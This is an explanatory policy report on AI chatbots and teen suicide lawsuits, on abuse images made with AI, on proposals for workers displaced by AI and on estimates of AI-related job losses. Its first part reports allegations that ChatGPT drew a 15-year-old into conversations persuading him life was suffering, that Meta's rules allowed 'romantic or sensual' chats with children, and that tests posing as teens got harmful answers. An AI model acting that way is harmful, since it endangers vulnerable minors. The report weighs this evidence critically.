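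One of the newest lawsuits, over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, in April 2026, tries to answer OpenAI's argument about earlier risk. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his father, says that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT drew him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* quotes his father's count of 32 mentions of "eudaimonia" or "flourishing" in three sessions. If the full logs support this account, the case would be stronger evidence than Raine that a chatbot can start a decline as well as worsen one. But many suicidal teenagers hide their distress, so the lack of a diagnosis does not prove that Mathias was well beforehand.

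Eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and Florida had filed its own in June. As Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent or adequate steps to identify which users were children. A state might win on either point without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, because these allegations concern what the company said, knew and collected.

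### What company records show

Companies hold records that could settle much of this dispute, but the public has seen few of them. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Snap and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on minors and how they make money from engagement. The commission used a power that lets it study an industry without suspecting a violation, so the order was not a finding of harm, though the companies' answers may provide evidence.

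Meta's internal rules are more direct evidence of what one company was willing to allow. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a Meta document on acceptable chatbot behavior permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the examples erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Staff had written the permission down and managers had approved it, so the problem was not only that the model behaved unpredictably. The document does not show how many children had such conversations.

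In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimate implies about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI did not give a separate figure for minors.

The number shows how many people take a crisis to ChatGPT, but not whether ChatGPT caused the crisis. Suicidal planning is common among teenagers in any case. In a 2023 survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), 16% of US high school students said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. OpenAI also reported that its newest model at the time behaved as the company wanted in 91% of a set of test conversations about self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The test conversations were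 deliberately hard, so 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use, but with so many people taking a crisis to ChatGPT, even a much lower rate would affect many of them.

### Tests and controlled trials

Researchers can test a chatbot by posing as a child. For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened ChatGPT accounts for invented 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It then sent the same 60 prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's interface for software developers and judged 53% of 1,200 responses harmful. That interface does not give the model the user's age, and the group had chosen the prompts to find failures. The result shows that the safeguards could fail often in this test, but not how often a typical 13-year-old would see a harmful answer.

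Brewster and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, tested 25 chatbots by posing as adolescents in health emergencies, including suicidal thoughts. General assistants responded appropriately about four times in five, and companions about one time in five. This supports the bills' special attention to companions. But a ban on companions alone would leave out general assistants such as ChatGPT, the subject of the best-known open lawsuits. Companies have released new models since both tests, so the results may no longer hold for current products.

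The best evidence of how chatbots affect their users, which tests of chatbots' answers don't measure, comes from randomized trials. The main ones enrolled adults. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) had 981 adults use ChatGPT every day for four weeks and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different conversation topics. People who chose to use it more ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this result has the same weakness as the loneliness survey. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one at all makes people lonelier.

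Other trials have found benefits. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025) tested a therapy chatbot in 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. After four weeks, the roughly half who were given the chatbot had improved more than those on a waiting list. Clinicians designed the chatbot and staff monitored its conversations, so the finding does not apply to commercial companion chatbots. It does show that conversation with an AI is not harmful in itself, at least for adults.

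The evidence that chatbots benefit minors comes mostly from what young people say themselves. In the Pew survey, about a quarter of all teenagers said chatbots had been extremely or very helpful for schoolwork, another quarter said somewhat helpful, and 3% said they were of little or no help. McBain and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 for *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults*. About 13% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 93% of those found it at least somewhat helpful. Users can find advice helpful even when it is flattering or wrong, and the survey could not reach anyone who had died. Still, a strict ban would take away something these young people value, and some of them may have no one else to ask.

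### AI-made abuse images

Harm from AI-made sexual images is much easier to trace to the technology, but the victims are hard to count. A classmate who uses an AI tool to turn a girl's photo into a nude and then posts it has harmed her, and the tool made the harm possible.

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) takes reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from technology companies and the public. It received about 67,000 reports linked to generative AI in 2024 and more than 1 million in 2025. A report may contain one file or many. It can concern an AI-generated image, a user's attempt to make one, or an existing photo of abuse that someone uploaded to an AI tool.

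A report can also concern training data, which explains most of the increase. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had sent the vast majority of the 2025 reports after checking material collected to train AI models against known abuse images. Such images show real and serious abuse, but AI did not make them. Amazon also said it had set its scanner to flag too much rather than too little, which produced many false positives. The jump from 67,000 to 1 million reports therefore cannot show that the number of AI-made abuse images grew fifteenfold.

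Surveys of young people measure the problem more directly. Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, questioned 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). One in 17 said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. Respondents may not know about such images or may be unwilling to report them, but a rate near this would mean many high school classes include a victim.

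### Would the deaths have happened anyway?

Because most teenagers use chatbots, some users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. For a rough estimate, suppose there are 20 million Americans aged 13 to 17 and 7 in every 100,000 die by suicide each year, which is close to recent rates. That makes 1,400 deaths a year. If 64% of teenagers use chatbots, as in the Pew survey, and users have the same risk as everyone else, about 900 of those who die each year would be chatbot users, or 17 a week. About 170 a year would have sought emotional support from one.

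If chatbots raised or lowered users' risk by 10%, there would be about 90 more or 90 fewer deaths a year. The lawsuits would look much the same in both cases, because families sue over deaths that a chatbot seems to have contributed to, and no one can sue over a death that a chatbot prevented. National statistics would not show which had happened either, because the total can change by 90 from year to year for other reasons.

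Comparing users with non-users does not solve the problem. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, daily AI users were lonelier than children who rarely or never use AI. If lonely children were three times as likely as others to die by suicide, the suicide rate would be about 25% higher among the daily users even if AI had no effect. To account for this, a researcher would have to measure loneliness, depression and earlier suicidal thoughts before the children started using chatbots, and then follow them for years.

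A randomized trial avoids this difficulty but needs many people if the outcome is rare. The table shows roughly how many teenagers a trial would need in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, by the usual statistical standard. The rate used for suicide attempts is 9%, the share of high school students who told the CDC they had attempted suicide in the past year.

| Outcome over one year | Effect to detect | Teenagers needed in each group |
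|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide | Risk rises by 10% | 23.5 million |
| Death by suicide | Risk doubles | 340,000 |
| Self-reported suicide attempt | Risk rises by 10% | 17,000 |

The first trial is impossible because it would need more teenagers than the country has. A large company or a federal agency could run the third, and it would not have to push anyone toward a chatbot because it would study teenagers who already use one. A company could randomly give half of their accounts a new safeguard, such as ending romantic role-play or alerting a parent sooner, and ask both groups about self-harm over the following year. This would test the design features that several bills would regulate, but it would not show how teenagers fare without a chatbot.

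To investigate whether chatbots contributed to teenagers' suicides, researchers could compare the chat logs of teenagers who died with those of living users of the same age who had disclosed similar suicidal thoughts. If harmful answers were much more common in the logs of those who died, the case that chatbots contributed would be considerably stronger. Only the companies have the logs for both groups, so the study would need their cooperation or a legal order.

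### Acting before such studies exist

Common Sense Media (2025) called for both action and further research, warning that unregulated AI companions could shape how "an entire generation approaches relationships and emotional support". The argument for acting before the research is complete is that long studies take years, while companies replace their models within months, so the results would always describe an older product. The possible harm also includes deaths, which cannot be undone. The companies that hold the best data have little reason to publish findings that plaintiffs could use against them.

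Ambrose thinks this reasoning leads to bad rules. She sees a "legislative reflex" to protect children from each new technology, and argues that lawmakers are copying measures that did not work for social media. She would fund more research, set rules for conversations about suicide and target documented harms, but would not ban chatbots for all minors or base policy on the idea of addiction. If some teenagers get advice from a chatbot that they would not ask an adult for, a ban could also lead to deaths, which would be even harder to trace.

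The two positions are closer on some measures than on others, because different rules require different evidence. The present evidence is enough to support requiring companies to refer suicidal users to a crisis line or to keep sexual role-play away from children. Such rules burden users little, and the tests and Meta's own document show that companies have failed on these points. The case for banning companions for everyone under 18 depends on the larger claim that these products do minors more harm than good overall, which no survey, lawsuit or trial described here establishes.

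An existing restriction may provide some of the missing evidence. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, as Robb notes. Users just under 18 lost access while those just over 18 kept it, though the two groups were otherwise much alike. If researchers could follow both groups, they could estimate how losing an AI companion affects 17-year-olds, including how many move to another app.

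## What has been proposed for workers displaced by AI?

Lawmakers lack good evidence on how AI is affecting jobs, and their most modest proposals for workers would only collect it. Others go further and would pay for training, put new duties on employers, or tax AI companies and spend the money on workers or the public. The federal measures are still bills and drafts, but California has enacted rules on layoff notices and on the use of software to fire workers.

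### Counting lost jobs

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, Hawley and Warner's bill in the U.S. Senate, would require companies to report layoffs due to AI within 30 days of the end of each quarter. They would also report how many people they hired because of AI, how many they are retraining, and how many positions they have decided not to fill. Each figure covers only changes "substantially due" to AI, a phrase the bill does not define. The Labor Department would decide which private companies must report, and would publish the results and the underlying data within 60 days of the quarter's end. The bill sets no penalty for companies that report falsely or not at all.

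An unfilled position counts only if someone held it at some point in the previous quarter. The report would therefore leave out an entry-level job that a company planned but never filled, or a job that had stood empty for six months before the company decided not to fill it.

Warner's Workforce Transparency Act of 2026 would set up voluntary reporting of AI use. According to the American Action Forum's summary, AI providers and their business customers could send the Labor Department aggregated data on how much people use AI for broad types of task, such as coding, translation and analysis. The data could include users' locations and age ranges. The department would publish the data and could not draw adverse conclusions about companies that declined to take part. Such data can show which kinds of work people use AI for, but not whether AI replaced an employee or helped one work faster.

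The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, from two Republican and two Democratic senators, would authorize $53.5 million over fiscal years 2026 to 2030 to improve forecasts of AI's effects on jobs. The money would fund surveys, tests of which workplace tasks AI can do, and employment projections for the occupations AI is most likely to change. Another bipartisan bill would create a commission to study AI's economic effects and recommend policies (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Rep. Jacobs, Rep. Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare American Workers*, 2026).

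### Training

The White House has a "non-regulatory" plan to add AI training to existing programs. It also wants land-grant universities to give technical assistance and run demonstration projects. These recommendations mainly concern teaching people to use AI, and they include no income support for people who have already lost their jobs.

The AI Workforce Training Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer (D-NJ) and Mike Lawler (R-NY), would give employers a tax credit for 30% of what they spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year. Courses and wages paid during training both qualify. The credit rewards employers for training the staff they keep, and they could claim it for teaching those staff to use a system that replaced their colleagues.

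Sen. Warner's National Workforce Transition Fund is the most ambitious training proposal. It would pay for tuition, grants to employers, individual training accounts and industry-designed training programs, according to his office. Its board would also fund pilot programs and report every year on whether the spending was effective. Warner's framework does not estimate how much the fund would receive. Without bonus depreciation, data center owners would still deduct the full cost of their equipment, but more slowly, so the Treasury would later lose part of the revenue it gained in the first years.

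### Layoff notices and automated management

Federal law requires employers with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice of certain mass layoffs, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*. The PREPARE Act would require them to say in the notice when AI was a substantial factor, estimate its effect and describe any retraining. A separate bill, the Fair Warning Act, would extend the notice period to 90 days for all covered layoffs, whatever the cause, according to Proskauer's *Congress Proposes Major Overhaul of WARN*.

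California's SB 951 became law on September 30, 2026. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that lawmakers removed much of it. The final law applies when an employer must already give notice of a mass layoff. If AI or other automation caused the layoff "in whole or in substantial part", the notice must describe the job functions the employer will automate. The state must publish summaries of the notices and, by 2028, report on how AI affects hiring.

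Earlier versions would have gone further. One would have let workers displaced by automation bid first for other jobs at employers with more than 100 workers. Several would have made employers notify the state of a "technological cessation in hiring", with penalties of up to $500 a day. The California Legislature defined this narrowly, as a permanent end to hiring for an occupation or position, caused "in whole" by AI or other automation. It expressly excluded an overall reduction in positions, so an employer that only hired fewer people would not have had to report anything.

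Other California measures concern how employers use software to manage workers. SB 7, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers. It would also have banned using these systems to punish workers for unionizing or to infer their religion, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025).

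Newsom signed a successor, SB 947, in September 2026. It keeps the ban on relying solely on software and adds rules for employers that rely "primarily" on it. They must have a person check the decision against other information, such as a manager's evaluation or the personnel file. Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting, says the worker must also receive written notice, a description of the data used and the name of someone who can explain the decision. These rules protect workers from careless or mistaken dismissal, but they do not stop an employer from replacing someone with AI after a manager reviews the decision.

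### Taxes, public jobs and a shorter week

In August 2026, Representatives Greg Casar of Texas, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California, all Democrats, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. It would tax large AI companies to pay for jobs in areas such as housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), companies would owe the greater of 2% of the value of the tokens their models process and 3% of their revenue from AI services and certain transactions with affiliates. Tokens are the small units of data that models read and produce.

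These rates apply while unemployment is 5% or lower, and they rise as it goes above that level. According to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from the policy-tracking service PRIA, the bill measures unemployment using U-4. U-4 counts the unemployed plus people who have stopped looking because they believe there is no work for them. A new Work Protection Administration would award grants to states, cities, nonprofits and others to hire people for at least 30 hours a week, with health coverage and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to 20% of the money could go to training.

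The program would start small. At the 3% rate, every $100 billion of taxable AI revenue would raise $3 billion a year, enough for 40,000 jobs if each job with these benefits cost $75,000 a year. A rise of one percentage point in US unemployment means about 1.7 million more people out of work, so offsetting mass unemployment would require a far higher tax rate or far more AI revenue.

Senator Brian Schatz has drafted a similar tax on AI companies' revenue, with federal support for state and local governments that hire displaced workers. A second draft would start an automatic federal response if unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two quarters in a row, according to *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon would end several tax breaks for data centers and tax their operators' gross receipts. He wants to give priority to people whom AI harms economically, according to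 *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy).

In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for a "robot tax" on large corporations, not just AI companies, with the revenue going to displaced workers, according to Rinehart (2025), a critic at the American Enterprise Institute. The same plan would make corporations share profits with workers and give workers seats on their boards (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*).

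Sanders and Representative Mark Takano of California also want a standard 32-hour workweek with no loss of pay or benefits, according to *Sanders, Takano Reintroduce Bill to Move Toward 32-Hour Workweek*, from Sanders' office. An employee who now works 40 hours would earn 25% more per hour. Employers that still needed the lost hours could hire more people, but they would also have a stronger reason to automate.

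Sanders' largest proposal, a U.S. Senate bill called the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would give the public a half share of the AI industry. Each covered company would issue new shares to the government until the government owned 50%. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, halving every existing owner's stake. If a company later issued more shares, including to employees, it would have to give the government an equal number.

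The bill would tax any company with over $200 million in yearly receipts from AI data centers, AI computing hardware, the largest models or advanced robotics. That covers far more companies than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the three Osmonbekov describes it as falling on, and would include the biggest chipmakers. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists this breadth first among the bill's practical problems.

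Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value on direct payments or on services such as health care and housing. Sanders estimates the first payments at about $1,000 per person, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. For 340 million people, that would cost $340 billion a year and require a fund worth $6.8 trillion. The bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell shares, so most of the money would have to come from dividends. Large US companies typically pay out less than 2% of their value in dividends each year, and fast-growing ones often pay nothing. The fund could use its votes and board seats to demand higher dividends, but these would leave the companies less to invest.

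AI companies have proposed milder ways to share their gains. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models, with the government redistributing the proceeds. OpenAI has proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and Anthropic has also proposed a sovereign wealth fund. Sanders' bill cites both fund proposals as evidence of industry support, but supporting a public stake is very different from agreeing to hand over half the shares. Neither company answered Fortune's questions about whether it supports the proposed taxes or public ownership.

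### How the proposals would treat one company

Suppose a publicly traded insurance company pays $10 million a year for an AI system to process claims. It lays off 300 of the 800 people at its California claims office. Across the country, it also leaves 700 jobs unfilled because of AI. People quit or retired from 500 of these jobs during the previous quarter. The other 200 are new entry-level positions.

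| Proposal | The 300 layoffs | The 700 unfilled jobs |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Company reports all 300 | Company reports 500 and omits the 200 entry-level jobs |
| Workforce Transparency Act | No count; company may share data on its use of AI | No count |
| AI Workforce Training Act | Up to $750,000 a year if the company keeps and trains all 300; nothing if it lays them off | Nothing |
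| Warner's transition fund | Training or tuition for the workers, or a grant to the company if it keeps them | No count; some job seekers might get tuition |
| PREPARE Act; California SB 951 | Company discloses AI's role in its layoff notice | Nothing |
| California SB 947 | A person checks the decisions if software mainly chose whom to dismiss | Nothing |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | AI supplier owes about $300,000 a year; workers may get publicly funded jobs | No extra tax; job seekers may get the same publicly funded jobs |
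| Sanders' wealth fund | About $1,000 a year each, if Congress chooses cash payments | The same for anyone the company did not hire |

Only the Clarity Act would make the company report any of the unfilled jobs. The layoff notices are also easy to avoid. If the company cut 30 people at each of ten offices, it would fall below the usual federal threshold and California's, which are both 50 people at one site. If it waited for 1,000 people to leave and replaced none of them, it would owe no notice. That would be easier on current employees but would shut out young people looking for a first job.

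The tax and the wealth fund do not depend on identifying the jobs lost to AI. The AI supplier would owe the same $300,000 even if its customer had laid off no one.

### Can anyone say that AI caused a layoff?

The insurer's report assumes that the insurer knows why each job disappeared. A company may adopt AI in the same year its sales fall and interest rates rise. And if AI lets ten people do the work of twelve without taking over any one person's duties, the company could reasonably report two lost jobs or none.

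Companies also have reasons to give a convenient answer about whether AI caused layoffs. An executive may tell investors that AI has made the company efficient rather than admit that it hired too many people. Another may avoid mentioning AI to prevent a dispute with a union. These incentives would be stronger if a tax or a benefit depended on the answer.

If officials had to decide which layoffs AI caused, their decisions could be inconsistent. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a federal program for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, Labor Department investigators had to decide whether trade had contributed importantly to a layoff. Some investigators approved far more petitions than others, so similar groups of workers could get different decisions.

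Imperfect reports would still have some value. A company that buys an AI system often writes down how many salaries it expects to save, and a regulator could check the company's reports against those plans, though the Clarity Act gives the Labor Department no explicit power to demand them. The act would also identify each company's industry and publish the underlying data. Researchers could then look for unusual job losses in industries that adopted AI quickly, without relying on each company's explanation. Casar's bill mostly avoids the need to identify which job losses AI caused by tying its tax rate to total unemployment. The drawback is that a recession unrelated to AI would also raise the tax.

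### Has retraining worked?

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) is the closest precedent for a federal program that retrains people displaced by AI. It combined training with longer unemployment benefits, and it stopped certifying new groups of workers in 2022. Two large evaluations of the program reached different conclusions.

The research firm Mathematica published the first in 2012, in a study for the Labor Department that compared participants with similar unemployed workers who had not taken part. Participants earned much less in the first two years, when many were in training, and still earned less in the fourth. A related analysis put the program's net cost to society at about $54,000 per participant.

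The economist Benjamin Hyman found a more favorable result in his 2018 paper, *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* He followed about 300,000 workers through Census records and used a natural experiment: some investigators approved petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) more readily than others. TAA approval raised a worker's total earnings over ten years by about $50,000, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the decade.

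Hyman's method is more convincing because people who choose to enter a program may differ from those who do not in ways that records do not show. He also followed workers for longer. Workers lose wages while they train full-time, so a four-year study captures most of that loss but only part of the benefit.

The type of training also matters. In a federal trial that randomly assigned job seekers to different levels of help, access to money for training did not raise earnings over 30 months, while personal help from employment counselors did. Programs that train people for specific jobs in one industry have done better, raising earnings by more than 10% in several randomized trials. This evidence favors the industry programs in Warner's fund over his individual training accounts. But the successful programs screened their applicants and served mostly low-wage workers, so an experienced claims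 adjuster might benefit less.

Retraining also requires jobs to train for. ITIF expects AI to create more work than it eliminates, and its *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) recommends more training and better unemployment insurance. Supporters of Casar's bill are preparing for a future with too few jobs. In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), an announcement from Rep. Greg Casar's office, Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator says the "most direct policy response to mass unemployment is mass employment". Training would be the cheaper response if job losses stayed within a few occupations, but if AI reduced the total number of jobs, a retrained worker might find one only by taking it from someone else.

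### Would a tax on automation slow useful investment?

It is hard for a tax on AI to both raise much money and greatly discourage the use of AI. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, point out that a tax high enough to reduce the use of AI sharply would leave less to tax and sacrifice some economic growth, while a tax low enough to bring in steady revenue would do little to slow AI down. A tax on AI tokens would also treat productive and wasteful uses the same. A hospital that used AI to read scans sooner would pay the same rate as an insurer that used it to replace its claims staff.

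Casar's office replies that the tax system already rewards automation, and that a tax on AI would partly offset this advantage. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxes labor at about 25% and equipment and software at about 5%. Michel's *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* rejects the estimate, citing criticisms of its methods. If the gap is real, Congress could also narrow it by ending the faster deductions for equipment. Leddy reports that the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy favors changing these deductions to treat automation and labor more equally.

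The Tax Foundation opposes ending the deductions only for data centers. Its analysts argue that Warner's and Wyden's plans would single out one kind of investment and could push it overseas. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute also warns that projects blocked in the United States would go abroad, but he predicts that companies would keep building data centers without subsidies because demand is strong.

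Both the hopes and the fears seem exaggerated at Casar's starting rates. If each of the insurer's 1,000 jobs cost $80,000 a year, it would save $80 million by spending $10 million on AI. A 3% tax would add at most $300,000, far too little to save the jobs or stop the purchase. The tax would mainly affect uses of AI that are barely worth their price, some of which help employees instead of replacing them. Much higher rates could change more decisions, both good and bad.

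The bill does have one provision aimed at job cuts. A company that runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, would pay the tax itself if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. That provision would bring back the problem of proving why a job disappeared.

Gordon and Patel would instead tax income from capital more heavily, since investors are likely to receive much of the gain from AI. A tax on unusually high profits would also leave sound investments worthwhile, though they warn that it might raise little for years. Casar objects to relying on profits for that reason. In a passage that Common Dreams quotes, he argues that a tax on AI use "works even if employers fire workers before AI companies show a profit." His argument is strongest if displacement comes quickly, because Congress would otherwise have time to reform taxes on capital first.

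In Brookings' *Future tax policy*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood find that some tax reforms make sense as AI begins to displace labor, while others would be counterproductive until AI systems become far more autonomous.

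## How many jobs has AI displaced so far?

Nobody knows how many jobs AI has displaced in the United States. Companies have blamed it for about 200,000 announced layoffs since 2023. That count omits jobs that companies left unfilled. A much larger estimate of 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs includes many that probably disappeared for other reasons.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, counted 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. They counted a job only if the company announced the layoff and named AI as the reason (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). A similar tally by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, had reached 214,218 by the end of November (CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). Through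 October, Challenger's total was about 193,000, within 10% of Goldman's.

Goldman's figure averages about 5,000 layoffs a month over 42 months. US employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in September 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026). If that was a typical month, companies blamed AI for about one layoff in 320. The comparison is rough, because a company may carry out an announced cut over several years or drop it.

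Announced job cuts attributed to AI have risen, but they vary widely from month to month. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 announced cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. The monthly total was a record 38,579 in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. These swings mostly reflect which large companies announced cuts in a given month and how they explained them, rather than changes in what AI can do. Procter & Gamble, for example, recently announced that automation would shrink its product-supply staff by 20% to 30%, but it has until 2030 to make the cuts.

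Companies can exaggerate AI's role in layoffs to impress investors, but they can also cite AI when no software has taken over the work. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, argues that the money for some roles is going to AI whether or not AI replaces the people in them. A company that dismisses 500 people to pay for data centers has cut jobs because of AI, but the work those people did may go undone.

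New York's experience suggests that many other employers keep quiet about AI's role in layoffs. In 2025 the state began requiring companies to say in mass-layoff notices whether AI was a cause. In the year after the change, according to Giella, no notice cited AI. Yet employers nationwide have blamed AI for 21% of the cuts they announced in 2026.

Those two results are hard to reconcile unless some companies exaggerate AI's role to investors, avoid formally admitting it to the state, or both. The state's question may also be too vague. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that until the state explains what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." Connecticut began requiring layoff notices to disclose whether AI played a role in October 2026, and California's requirement takes effect in July 2027, so researchers will soon be able to check whether New York is unusual.

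### Jobs that companies never filled

A company can shrink without layoffs by not replacing people who leave. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the nonprofit RAISE US tried to measure this in a November 2026 report, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. RAISE US funds training for workers affected by AI. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026).

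*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by researchers who extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to the present. On that trend, the country would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. It has about 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer.

The size of the shortfall depends heavily on how fast we assume white-collar employment would have grown without AI. The shortfall is 4.5% of the expected jobs, built up over about seven years. If growth after 2019 would have been about 0.65 percentage points a year slower than assumed even without AI, there would be no shortfall. An aging population or lower immigration could explain part of such a slowdown.

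The same report also finds, without using a trend line, that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. General economic weakness therefore can't explain the loss, but the report mentions higher interest rates and the reversal of heavy hiring during the pandemic as other possible causes.

The timing supports this caution. The decline began only a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, when few companies had AI that could do an employee's work. The Federal Reserve had also raised interest rates from near zero to almost 5% in a year. AI is a more plausible cause of the recent losses than of the early ones.

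According to the report, the entry-level share of job postings in industries where AI use is widespread averaged 3% to 8% lower in the 12 months to June 2026 than it had since 2021. Across the broader economy, the share barely changed. Comparing industries is more informative than the trend line, although the industries that use AI most, such as software, also hired unusually fast in 2021 and so had more hiring to reverse.

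White-collar hiring may also be recovering. Job openings in October 2026 rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services (Irwin, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, 2026). The government first estimated that the economy added 165,000 jobs that month, about 70,000 of them in professional and business services (Marketplace, *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround*, 2026). But officials later removed 78,000 jobs from the combined totals for September and October (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). If white-collar hiring kept growing for a year while companies used more AI, the case that AI caused the shortfall would be much weaker.

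### Workers in their early twenties

The best-known evidence that AI has reduced employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used monthly records from the payroll company ADP, which cover millions of US workers, and divided occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do.

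From late 2022 to July 2025, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6% among people aged 22 to 25 but rose by 6% to 9% among older workers. A fall in demand for software or customer service, for example, should have hurt both age groups, so the difference suggests that something was affecting beginners in particular.

The economists also compared young workers in more and less exposed jobs at the same company in the same month. This controls for anything that affects a company's whole staff equally, such as falling sales. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs had fallen 13% relative to those in the least exposed, a figure that a November 2025 revision raised to 16%. In August 2026, a study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, put young workers' employment in highly exposed occupations about 19% below its expected level, according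 to *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026).

Critics point out that a company's troubles seldom affect all its staff equally. When borrowing becomes expensive, a company may stop hiring junior programmers long before maintenance workers. A tax change in 2022 also made software developers more expensive to employ, because companies had to spread the deduction for their salaries over several years. But Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found a similar pattern when they excluded technology companies and computer occupations, so software alone does not explain the result. They also found that the losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, not in those where it mainly assists them, which higher interest rates would not obviously cause. AI therefore probably caused part of the decline, though the study does not show how much.

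Young people's share of a workforce can fall sharply even without layoffs, because workers age out of the group. At large public technology companies, workers aged 21 to 25 fell from 15.0% of staff in January 2023 to 6.8% in July 2025, according to compensation data published by ABC 17 News. If a company hired no one in this age group and its workforce stayed the same size, half of its young workers would turn 26 within two and a half years, and their share would fall from 15% to about 7.5%. The data show that these companies nearly stopped hiring young people, possibly because of AI, high interest rates or overstaffing in 2021.

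AI is not the main or only cause of graduate unemployment either, according to a report described by Hale (2026) in *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*. Goldman's research on displaced workers found that AI added about five weeks to a job search and that people aged 35 and older, rather than younger people, fared worst, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*.

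### Studies that find little effect

In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale University found no clear sign that AI had disrupted the labor market as a whole. Its researchers used the government's monthly household survey to measure how much the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They calculated the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the earlier mix. That share was only about one percentage point higher than at the same stage of the internet's spread, and the faster change had begun before ChatGPT came out. The lab reached the same conclusion in its updates over the following months.

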